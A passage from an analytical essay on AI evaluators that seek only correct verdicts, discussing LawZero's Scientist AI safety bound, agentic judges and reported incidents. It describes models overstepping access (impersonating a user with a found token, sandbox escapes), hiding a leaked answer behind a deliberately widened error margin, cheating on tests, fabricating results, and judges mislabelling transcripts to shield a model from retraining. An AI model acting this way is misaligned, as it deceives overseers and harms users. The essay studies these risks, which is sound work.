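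The bank example has three such values, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so somebody has to decide which one to publish. LawZero's publications suggest different rules for choosing. Fornasiere and colleagues mention choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by picking the value that commits least about the future. That would presumably be 0.6, and publishing it would make a bank run six times as likely as publishing 0.1 would. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows the scaffold to prefer the value with the lower predicted harm, provided the rule is explicit and open to audit. This second rule seems much better, but it expresses a preference about outcomes. Treating predictions as interventions keeps that preference out of the predictor but doesn't remove the need for one.

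### Is accuracy a goal like any other?

The July paper itself raises the objection that a sufficiently capable system with any persistent goal may come to pursue survival and resources. Predicting accurately appears to be such a goal, so a system trained to minimise its prediction error might learn to make the world easier to predict.

The paper answers that training adjusts the predictor according to its accuracy but does not reward it for acting to bring accuracy about. The data are fixed before training starts, so a predictor that would one day simplify the world, or manipulate the collection of new data, gets no better score. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

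This reply draws a sensible distinction, but it doesn't show that a verdict seeker is safe. The paper claims that its predictor wants nothing, not that wanting to be accurate is safe. An agentic judge trained with rewards for running tests and then giving correct verdicts does score better for actions that improve its accuracy. Even if LawZero is right about why its predictor is safe, that reasoning gives no assurance about such a judge.

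The reply also does not rule out that a training procedure that never rewards a goal could still produce a system that has one, either by accident or because some internal planning process happened to predict the data well. The paper's main theorem is about that possibility.

### The safety bound

The theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The bound is

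$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor at training step } t) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

We sort all possible predictors into bands by how far they are from the honest posterior, as measured by $J$. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's starting weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

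The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times what it was at the start, so it is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is an average of these shares, so it can't exceed that limit either. The paper acknowledges that the theorem is just algebra once one grants the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. The bound is therefore useful only if $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. If training made dangerous predictors a billion times more common in the example, the bound would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

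According to the paper, $R_{\text{shell}}$ might be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In its example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms its users. For this harm to happen, the predictor must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 people. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

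The paper offers this figure only as an illustration and doesn't assume independence, but the figure is so small almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. A single mistaken belief, for instance that gradual persuasion never harms anyone, could cause a predictor to make all 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band had that belief, then $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 1%, not $10^{-20000}$. Similarly, one misunderstanding about memory errors could make a judge of programs wrong about every program that has them. According to the paper's appendix, its estimate weakens if the harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors commonly vary. The hope is that training will penalise such a belief, because a required share of the training questions concerns safety.

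The paper argues that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because, under consequence-invariance, training gets no signal about consequences and so could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure $C_{\text{bad}}$, and the paper acknowledges that neither number can be computed in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would show that a proposed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too low, but failing to find any would not prove that the value is right.

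The safety case needs two further assumptions:

- Nobody has chosen the prior or the training data to steer the system towards harm.
- The honest posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail.

Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure that their combined effect on the risk of harm is small. Suppose the system releases a thousand answers and each raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, well below the threshold. If the increases add up, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

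The paper's claims do not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, malicious queries, interactions among several predictors, or agents built on top of a predictor. The theorem also measures danger by the system's own ideal beliefs, $P_n$, rather than by what actually happens, so a predictor that causes some hazard can still count as safe if nothing in the data indicates that hazard.

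### What critics doubt

A predictor might contain a hidden planning process with its own goals, one that gives accurate answers almost everywhere and false ones when it matters. The July paper argues that such a process would have to either show up in the explanations or make the coordinated errors that the theorem treats as rare. But it acknowledges that a network may have beliefs it never puts into words, and that getting a model to report everything it knows is an unsolved problem. A hidden planner could also be a single cause of many coordinated errors.

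*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a different criticism, of an earlier theorem from 2025 by Bengio and collaborators. That theorem bounds the probability of harm only if the system's set of possible theories includes the true one. The essay argues that for a system that deals with the whole world, checking this condition amounts to checking that its picture of the world is adequate, which is what the guarantee was needed for. The proof of the new bound doesn't use the condition, but the paper's argument for accuracy does. The paper defends the condition by noting that language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific theory. That makes it likely that the set contains the truth, though not that a real training run will find it.

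The same essay points out that no theorem about training can prevent someone from wrapping the predictor in code that gives it goals. LawZero plans to do this. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio described turning the honest predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, then choosing actions based on the answers. Bengio believes similar mathematics can make this safe, but the July paper leaves such agents to future work.

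Other critics argue that a successful Scientist AI would fail in the same way agents do. Asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan whose first step is to build a powerful agent. The guardrail is meant to catch this by estimating the harm from releasing the plan. The criticism is stronger if any part of the system searches for the plan most likely to succeed, because the usual reasons for acquiring resources then apply to the plans it finds, even if the predictor describes them honestly. Critics also worry that agents could fool a less capable predictor that monitors them, and Wiblin reports the concern that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

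### Judging a fixed record

Scientist AI performs no experiments and seeks no new evidence, so a judge built this way could only assess a fixed record, such as a program, its test results and the log of the agent that wrote it. It would have no reason to seize another computer or question the programmer, because it does not aim for a better answer than the record allows.

The shortest-route program illustrates the drawback. Suppose the record contains a thousand correct answers on random maps, none with a road of length zero. The predictor assigns a 90% probability to the program being correct and 10% to it having the zero-length bug. Its expected Brier loss is 0.09, and it gathers no more evidence. A verdict seeker would run the program on a map with a zero-length road, which would show whether the bug is present.

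The predictor has the information needed to choose the test, but nothing makes it choose. When asked, it gives a 10% chance that the program fails on that map and an almost zero chance that it fails on another random map. More reasoning can sometimes replace a test, since the generator might find the bug by reasoning about the code. But no amount of reasoning about last week's log will show whether a live service is working now.

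### Do systems that choose their data infer better?

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will abandon tools for agents for two reasons. The first is economic. If a human who approves each trade accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed, so a competitor that removes the human will win. The second matters more for judges. Gwern holds that agents are better even at pure inference, because a system that chooses what to look at, compute and ask next learns more from the same effort.

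Suppose a program works on small inputs and fails on every input above some unknown size, and a judge wants to locate that size to within 1% of the possible range. The judge needs seven tests if it always tests the middle of the remaining interval, but about 200 if it tests sizes drawn at random. The advantage of choosing tests grows with the precision required, because each chosen test halves the interval, while halving it with random tests requires doubling the total number of tests.

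Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can never do worse than a tool. An agent can always decline to act, and then it is a tool, so it does at least as well as the tool everywhere and better wherever acting helps. The proof resembles Good's theorem on free evidence and has similar limits. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also covers only performance, not safety, and an agent that could behave like a tool may not do so.

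Critics of Scientist AI add that observation alone can't reveal what causes what. If programs with long comments have fewer bugs, the comments may prevent bugs, or careful programmers may write both longer comments and better code. Changing the comments and counting the bugs would settle it. A passive system can learn from experiments that other people ran, and the data described in the July paper is expected to include them, but the system would still lack results from experiments nobody thought to do.

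Recent work suggests that the importance of seeking evidence depends on the subject. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a system can check candidate solutions with very little time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Progress in biomedicine requires a loop in which results change the hypotheses and the hypotheses suggest new experiments. In Zitnik's proposal, though, scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI reviews the hypotheses and keeps the record. The AI's role is therefore much closer to that of a predictor working with human investigators than to that of an autonomous agent.

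A sandbox helped Deng and colleagues' untrained code judge on easier problems, but a much larger model did well on the harder ones just by reading. A strong predictor may therefore lose little by not seeking evidence when the text in front of it settles the question. On questions about the state of the world, Gwern's argument seems right, and LawZero's claim in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that accuracy and safety do not trade off holds only when the evidence is fixed.

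### A predictor with a search program around it

LawZero addresses this by having separate code, which people can inspect, decide what to look up or run, while the predictor only makes estimates. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same division for agents in general. The scaffold receives the goal and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the action's effects. The paper recommends adding other, partly independent checks in case the predictor is wrong.

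The search code for a judge of programs could be very simple. For each test on a list, it queries the predictor for the probability that the program will pass, and for the probability that the program is correct if it passes and if it fails. It then calculates how much the test would reduce the expected loss. In the shortest-route example, another random map would reduce the loss by almost nothing and the zero-length map would reduce it by 0.09, so the code runs the program on the zero-length map, adds the result to the record and queries the predictor again.

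As a whole, this system is a verdict seeker, because it chooses its evidence to get one verdict right. Separating the parts still has advantages. Designers can read in the code whether the system is meant to get one verdict right or many, which they can't tell from an ordinary judge's past verdicts. They can also limit the list of tests, set a penalty for each, and have the guardrail estimate a test's harm before it runs. The predictor doesn't gain from a longer search, so it has no reason to exaggerate what the next test would reveal.

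However, the search can still cause harm even when the predictor's estimates are honest. In the earlier example, a program has a 50% chance of crashing this month. If the possible actions include triggering the crash, the predictor correctly predicts that this action would make a crash certain. The expected loss would fall from 0.25 to zero, so the search code picks that action. The system therefore has the same incentive to control the facts as any other verdict seeker, even though it involves no deception or hidden goal.

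A designer could automate a check for this, but it would miss some cases. Observation alone can't change a well-calibrated forecast on average, so the code could reject any action that does. It would allow the zero-length test, which moves the probability from 0.9 to 1 nine times in ten and to 0 once in ten, for an average of 0.9. It would reject triggering the crash, which always moves the probability from 0.5 to 1. But it would also allow an action that tosses a coin and either crashes the program or deletes it, because the average stays at 0.5. It is safer to allow only actions that can't affect the fact in question, or to count the crash as a harm and let the guardrail block it. The guardrail's protection comes from a view about which outcomes are bad, not from the search for truth.

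A fixed list of tests also gives up much of what Gwern says agents are good at, since the most revealing test may be one that nobody listed. A model could be trained to invent tests, but the theorem doesn't cover such a model. The July paper says that any learned component that selects tool calls should be judged by whether it improves the predictor's accuracy, not by whether it achieves some effect in the world. This is also how one would train a verdict seeker, since the component would learn to take whatever actions make answers more accurate.

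The designers could instead let an untrusted agent investigate and have the predictor judge what it brings back. The agent's preferences wouldn't enter the estimate directly, but they could still bias the evidence. An agent that wants the program to pass might run a hundred tests and submit only the ninety that succeeded. Contextualisation helps a little, because the predictor can treat the results as a selection made by the agent and lower its confidence if such agents often leave things out. But it still can't request the other ten. Code that records every test as it runs would stop the agent from hiding results, but the agent would still decide which tests to run.

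## What judges and research agents that search have done

Many AI judges and research agents of 2025 and 2026 choose their own searches and tests, and the companies that build them publish at least some of what goes wrong. Their behavior is the closest thing to evidence about how a verdict seeker would act, although nobody has trained an AI to want only a correct verdict.

### How judges search, and how much it helps

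A November 2026 survey by You and colleagues recorded which tools 34 judges use. Running code and searching were the most common. Some judges follow a fixed rule, such as sending every mathematical answer to a solver. Others choose more freely, searching only when their evidence looks weak or using one result to decide what to check next. The most active judges, which come closest to a verdict seeker, create new evidence by running their own tests or operating the application they are judging.

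Some judges also decide when to stop testing. In January, You and colleagues described a judge of image generators that tracks how much it is still learning and stops once it has enough evidence. Designers who include such a rule care about the resources that testing uses, because a judge seeking only a correct verdict would never stop if testing used none.

The January survey presented tools as a way for judges to rely on execution instead of intuition. By November the evidence was more mixed. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three that only read. On each benchmark, the judge sees pairs of answers and picks the better one, and the figures show the percentage it picked correctly.

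| Judge | Agentic? | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Yes | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Yes | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Yes | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

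TIR-Judge leads on the first two benchmarks, by almost ten points on RM-Bench, and is a point behind the best reader on JudgeBench. The other four agentic judges score below all three readers on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Even within mathematics, TIR-Judge's advantage depends on the benchmark. It gets 91.9% of the mathematics pairs right on RM-Bench, compared with 83.9% for the best reader, but only 71.8% on JudgeBench, compared with 83.2%.

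The table doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the judges also differ in their underlying models and training. The benchmarks also favour judges that only read, since a fixed pair of answers often contains most of what a judge needs. You and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons only partly capture active evidence-seeking. A better test gives one judge the same cases with and without tools, as Deng and colleagues did. Before training, their judge gained little from its sandbox on hard problems. TIR-Judge is consistent with this, since its developers used reinforcement learning to teach it when and how to call its tools.

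Searching takes time and computing power, and more of both when each check depends on the one before. This makes agentic judges awkward for content moderation or training, where verdicts have to come quickly. A judge that searches can also go wrong in more ways. It may check the wrong claim, trust a weak source or misread a test result, and if it keeps a memory, it may carry the mistake into later cases. Its verdict can still look well supported after such a mistake.

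Access to tools can also expose a judge to prompt injection, in which a web page or submitted program contains text written to look like instructions to the judge. Judges that work in teams can pass such instructions on to each other. A judge may also misuse a tool or cause side effects. The survey by You and colleagues lists these as open problems but doesn't count cases, so it gives little evidence of how often they occur.

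In 2026, Anthropic used an agentic search to check whether its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search went through roughly 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them.

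The newest judges in the January survey can revise their own marking criteria as they work. A truth-only evaluator that did this could choose criteria that are easy to apply, so that its verdicts would match the mark $M$ more often without getting closer to the fact $Y$. You et al. raise the more general worry that it is hard to keep a judge stable while it modifies itself.

### Answers from places the testers had not intended

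BrowseComp uses 1,266 questions to measure how well a model can find information on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on it after an improved detection program found answers reached by "unintended solutions". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the program flagged 11 such answers in a run where one agent delegated work to several others, and 3 in a run with a single agent. Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

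The model being tested also found web pages discussing the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of human knowledge. Anthropic had blocked some websites in advance, and it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript for signs that this had happened. Staff checked the transcripts it flagged and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. A later version of the detection program found three cases that this process had missed.

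| Model and test | Unintended solutions found later | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam with web access | 3 | 53.1% | 53.0% |

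Eleven answers out of 1,266 is just under 1%. The one-agent figures include only the cases that the first version of the program missed, so they are lower limits. Anthropic's correction notice mentions "leaks" and an updated list of blocked sources, which implies that the models could find some of the benchmark's answers. It doesn't separate the cases where a model found a leaked answer by accident from any where it went looking for one, and that difference matters a good deal for what the case shows about the model's aims.

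Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the flagged questions from the multi-agent runs. Opus 4.6 then got 8 of its 11 right, and Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of 11. This suggests that Opus 4.6 probably didn't need the leaks to answer most of these questions.

An evaluator that wanted only the truth would also have used the leaked answers, so these cases don't show that the models wanted better marks. A published answer key is excellent evidence of the right answer, and often the easiest to get. The testers cared how the model reached its answer because they were measuring its browsing skill, but an evaluator that seeks only a correct verdict has no reason to avoid the key.

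A judge that wants its verdict to match the facts and one that wants to match the answer key would act differently when the key is wrong. Suppose each finds a leaked label marking a program correct, but also finds a valid input on which the program fails. The first would report that the program is faulty, and the second that it is correct. Testers could plant a few false labels and see whether a judge follows them or its own evidence. The BrowseComp corrections can't show which aim a model has, because a model with either aim would copy a correct key.

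In the same tests, Anthropic limited how many tokens (short pieces of text) Opus 4.6 could process before answering, and told it the limit. The model answered most questions without using its full allowance. On very hard ones, raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million helped substantially. This fits the earlier argument that the resources needed to answer a question depend on how hard it is.

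Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 benefited from a higher limit, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Extra computing power may therefore become more useful to an evaluator as it improves, which would strengthen any incentive to seek it. But Anthropic set the limit, so the experiment measured how well the models used the computing power they had and did not test whether they would try to get more.

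### Using access that nobody had granted

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic let its staff use early versions for ordinary work and asked them to report anything surprising. In one report, a model fairly clearly overstepped to obtain information. It needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for that. It found a login token for a messaging service on the computer it was using. It used the token to post its question, under its user's name, to a question-answering bot in a public channel.

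The model slightly harmed someone else to get its evidence. Anthropic had deliberately given it broad permissions on that computer, so it didn't break in, but permission to use a computer doesn't include permission to speak as its owner. The obvious alternative was to ask the user. A verdict seeker would ask only if that was at least as good a way to get the answer, since impersonating someone doesn't lower its score.

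This was one case among hundreds of observations from staff. Anthropic also had another model monitor about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work, and the monitor found occasional further cases of Opus 4.6 aggressively searching for login tokens.

Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, went further. In a number of instances, Anthropic reports, they searched for credentials or tried to escape a sandbox or raise their own permissions. In several, they reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including credentials for messaging and code storage. Some attempts came after the surrounding software had warned the model not to work around the obstacle. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds in its internal use, nearly all with early versions. It is fairly confident that the models were trying to finish a user's task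 and weren't pursuing a hidden goal.

A credential may open a database or a second computer, so a system could use one to find evidence or to gain resources. Many of these incidents are therefore hard to classify without knowing the task. They do show that a system can collect access without any grand ambition, because an obstacle in an ordinary job was enough to prompt it. But in none of them did a model seize computing power to answer a question, as Minsky's machine does.

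The behaviour had become rare by September but hadn't disappeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. It did so in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, again to finish the user's task. An external tester also saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

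A rate below one in 10,000 can still mean many workarounds for a judge that handles many cases. Suppose a judge handles 100,000 cases a day, as OpenAI's code reviewer does, and takes 14 steps on each, the low end for the Qwen Team's judge of coding tasks. If each step counts as one completion, that is 1.4 million completions a day, and a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 140 workarounds. Most would probably be trivial. The real number could be far lower, because a judge in a well-equipped sandbox meets fewer obstacles than an assistant on a company's network.

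### A leaked answer and an attempt to hide it

An early version of Mythos Preview had to estimate a number and was instructed not to read certain database records, which contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked figure without telling anyone about the leak. It also gave a wider margin of error than it needed, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

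Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic describes a model that came across a forbidden answer, tried to solve the problem independently and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. This may be a second episode or a different account of the first.

Researchers at Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during the database episode. They found nothing worrying when the model wrote the search, which suggests the leak was an accident. Once the answer appeared, patterns they associate with cheating and privileged information became strongly active. Patterns linked to avoiding suspicion became active next, as the model chose its margin of error.

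A verdict seeker would also have used the leaked figure, but it would have had no reason to widen the margin. The wider margin made the report a less accurate statement of what the model believed. In the program-judging task, suppose a leaked label makes the judge 99% sure that a program is correct, but it reports 90% to avoid attention. Its expected Brier loss rises from 0.0099 to 0.018. If somebody might void a suspiciously good verdict, and a voided verdict counts as a loss of 1, the lower report still reduces the judge's overall expected loss when it cuts the risk of voiding by more than about 0.8 percentage points. An evaluator that cares only about whether the program is correct would report 99% anyway.

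So Mythos Preview cared about something besides the truth of its answer, perhaps its score, its users' trust or staying out of trouble. Some evidence points to the score. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was considering how a grader would score its work, and in one of them it considered how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. None of this appeared in its written reasoning.

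In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and the company found no clear case in the final version. These rates include only the cases that monitoring caught, and cover-ups are harder to catch than most misconduct.

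### Finding things out compared with getting things done

If seeking only an answer makes a system safer, models should misbehave less when their task is to find something out than when it is to change something. The surveys and company reports described here don't make this comparison. They usually sort incidents by what the model did wrong, such as cheating, deceiving or destroying data, and not by the kind of task it had. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and workplace settings and found it significantly less likely to take harmful actions. That category includes unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and getting around controls, so the result doesn't show whether the model improved more on one kind of task than the other.

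Two incidents with Opus 4.6 are closely matched. In one, the model needed information and used a token it had found to question the bot. In the other, a user asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but it wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system and used a token it knew belonged to someone else. Seeking information therefore didn't prevent the model from using a token it had found, but two incidents are too few to tell whether it makes this behaviour less frequent.

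The most serious recorded incidents happened during tasks that asked models to act. Anthropic found four cases in its cybersecurity transcripts in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an incident in July 2026 in which experimental OpenAI agents, during internal cybersecurity research, got around restrictions, set up unauthorised communication channels and reached systems outside their test environment. These incidents don't show that information tasks are safe, because cybersecurity tests ask models to practise attacks, which makes break-ins more likely than an ordinary research question does.

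Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of a set of coding tasks when it had only minimal instructions, compared with about 1% of BrowseComp questions in the run with several agents. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic had made the coding tasks impossible to solve honestly. With instructions not to cheat and to say if a task was unreasonable, the model cheated on 23% of the coding tasks. It might behave just as badly on an impossible research question, but the BrowseComp figures don't show whether it would.

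A fair comparison would change only the task the model is given. Researchers could put a faulty program from a coding contest in a sandbox with a file of hidden tests that the model is told not to open. In half the runs they would ask the model whether the program is correct, and in the other half they would ask it to repair the program. The tools, the time limit and the usefulness of the file would have to be as similar as possible for both tasks. The researchers would then count how often the model opened the file, tried to leave the sandbox or changed the scoring under each task.

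Such a study would need tempting situations to keep the number of runs manageable. If one group opened the file in 1% of runs and the other in 2%, the researchers would need about 2,300 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 0.01% and 0.02%, they would need about 235,000 runs per group.

### What the models were trained to want

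None of these systems seeks only a correct verdict. Anthropic trains Claude models on human and AI feedback to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a model may be trying to finish a job, please a user and avoid trouble at the same time. Some of the reckless searching may come from a drive to finish tasks, which a truth-only evaluator might lack, so these models' behavior could overstate the danger of such an evaluator. It could also understate the danger, because the models have learned some regard for people, which a truth-only evaluator would lack by definition.

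Several observations show models pursuing aims besides accuracy. Opus 4.6 sometimes made up results when a tool failed, which made its work look complete without improving its answer. During training, it sometimes worked out the correct answer to a mathematics or science question and then, after long and confused reasoning, gave a different one. An evaluator that sought only a correct verdict would not do either on purpose. The judges that mislabelled transcripts to protect a model from retraining also had aims besides accuracy.

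Anthropic has some evidence about where the recklessness comes from. It took transcripts in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misconduct, and had two versions of the model continue them. One version had been trained only to predict text, and the other had also gone through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The fully trained version cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly more often, but deceived and took destructive actions somewhat less often. A search of the training data suggested that training had sometimes rewarded closely related behaviour.

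This supports the view that rewards for completing tasks teach a model to take shortcuts. Anthropic acknowledges that the first part of each transcript may already push any model towards misconduct, which weakens the evidence. The experiment also doesn't show whether rewards for correct verdicts would have the same effect. But an agentic judge learns from rewards too, and training could strengthen a habit of reading forbidden files if nothing penalises it.

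Another experiment on Mythos Preview had more hopeful results. Researchers strengthened internal patterns associated with being perfectionist, cautious or analytical just before the model chose whether to do something destructive. The model then paused to reason more often and took fewer destructive actions. Strengthening patterns associated with peace and relaxation had the opposite effect. In this model, at least, a disposition towards rigour seems to go with care about consequences. The link may come from human writing, where people who are careful about one thing tend to be careful about others, and a system trained from the start to value only correct verdicts might not inherit it.

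## Harm done in the course of inquiry, and limits on the means

An evaluator that wants only a correct verdict doesn't care what its investigation destroys, discloses or disrupts, and this is probably the most serious objection to giving it only that goal. It will never settle for a less certain answer to spare somebody harm, as a decent human investigator sometimes will, such as a pathologist who weighs the pain of another biopsy.

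Suppose a company asks an evaluator whether its live payment system has a fault that loses transactions under heavy load, and the evaluator has time for only one investigation. Reading the system's logs would lower the evaluator's expected loss by 0.04. A stress test, which floods the system with simulated payments, would lower it by 0.10 but cause an outage that leaves shops unable to take cards for an afternoon. A verdict seeker would run the stress test even if the outage lasted a month, because the outage doesn't affect its score. Even if stress-testing a copy of the system lowered the expected loss by 0.08, the verdict seeker would still take down the live system for the extra 0.02.

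This argument assumes less than the one about seizing resources. The evaluator could do harm while investigating a single question if it has access to something other people rely on, even if it doesn't plan far ahead or outwit anybody.

Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that "scientifically illuminating real-world experiments can be harmful", but reply that Scientist AI performs none. Designers of an agentic judge can't say the same, because the judge runs tests to find things out.

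### Secrets and side effects

Learning or revealing something can also do harm. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) argues that AI agents will try to observe what others want to keep secret, because better observations improve their predictions and so raise their utility. Hibbard adds that an agent will spy or lie only if doing so raises its utility. A verdict seeker usually has no reason to lie in its verdict, but it often has a reason to spy. If programmers have discussed a suspected bug in private messages, reading those messages will improve its verdict on their program, and it gives no weight to their wish for privacy.

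An evaluator can also give away secrets people have trusted it with. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested research agents that answer chains of questions using a company's private documents and the web. In one example, an agent searches the web for the 2020 traffic growth of a company called Lee's Market, then searches for something else that equals 15%. Someone who sees only these searches can guess that the company's traffic grew by 15%.

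Gurung and colleagues trained two versions of a small model. They rewarded both for finding and choosing the right documents, and penalized only the second for searches that gave away private information.

| Version of the model | Chains answered fully correctly | Chains that leaked private information | Web searches per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
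| Trained for the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

The task-only version learned to search more, and an observer could learn more from the extra searches, even though the training didn't reward leaking. The privacy penalty removed most of the leaks and lowered the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points, partly because the model learned to leave names out. It named the company in 16.8% of its searches, compared with 42.9% before training.

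The result fits the objection closely, although the test was severe, because the AI model acting as the observer saw every search, and narrow, because the documents came from only three companies. A different observer, Claude Opus 4.7, found more leaks in all three versions but ranked the versions in the same order.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a more visible kind of harm, changes that an agent had no permission to make. Eleven models each attempted 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made at least one unauthorised change, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel one. The rate was 12.8% among runs counted as successful, but these included every run on an ambiguous request, because the benchmark set no goal for those. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an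 unauthorised change.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a completed task with harmful side effects, and warns that users reassured by the success may overlook the harm. A correct verdict could likewise lead people to overlook harm done in reaching it. The evaluator that caused the outage would get a perfect score in an audit that only compared verdicts with the facts.

### Good values or a penalty on the means

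One remedy is to give the evaluator good values. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI with full coverage of human values would foresee the consequences of its acts and avoid acts whose consequences people would reject, and that a powerful system without such values would be dangerous even if it only wanted to answer questions. Hibbard thinks harmful instrumental actions are too numerous and subtle to list and guard against one by one, and so proposes a utility function that expresses human values. An AI would have to learn those values statistically because people can't adequately write them down as rules.

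Such values would prevent the outage, but they would also make the evaluator care about the consequences of its verdict. As the calculation about biased experts showed, even a small difference between its values and its users' values can then give it a reason to misreport.

A narrower remedy is to make the evaluator care about the harm done by its investigation and nothing else beyond accuracy. This is the earlier penalty on inquiry, with $\lambda$ as its weight, except that only harm counts towards it. If $e$ stands for the acts by which the evaluator gathers evidence, and $h(e)$ for the harm they do, its utility is

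$$U = S(q,Y) - \lambda h(e).$$

In the payment example, reading the logs is worth 0.04 if it does no harm, and the stress test is worth $0.10 - \lambda h$, so the evaluator runs the stress test only if $\lambda h$ is below 0.06. If it can test a copy instead, it uses the live system only if $\lambda h$ is below 0.02.

The penalty doesn't distort the verdict. The evaluator has finished its tests by the time it reports, so $h(e)$ is the same whatever it reports, unlike the bonus $kq$ for a favourable report. Its best report is therefore still its true belief. This means an evaluator can care about the harm its tests do without caring what its verdict brings about.

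Restraint makes the evaluator somewhat less accurate, but users can see this in the verdict. It might report 80% confidence after only reading the logs, when it could have reported 89% after running the stress test. The company can then decide whether the extra certainty is worth an outage.

The form of the score also limits how much harm the evaluator will do. An evaluator judging one yes-or-no question can gain at most 0.25 from evidence, so it will never choose an act whose penalty $\lambda h$ exceeds 0.25. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) recommends a bounded main goal for the same reason, since an agent with unlimited gains might find one large enough to outweigh any penalty. A long-run accuracy maximiser needs a larger $\lambda$ because its gains add up over many questions.

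### What the penalty must leave out

Honest reporting remains optimal only if neither the verdict nor the penalty gives the evaluator a reason to change $Y$. A penalty on tests doesn't stop an evaluator from making a self-fulfilling forecast, and it can create a new reason to change $Y$. Suppose the stress test causes an outage only if the payment system is faulty. An evaluator that can edit the system and suspects a particular fault could repair it before the test, avoid the penalty and truthfully report that the system works. The shops would be better off, but the company would never learn that its programmers had released a faulty system. As with the examiner who rewrote a candidate's answer, the remedy is to define $Y$ as the state of the system when the company asked.

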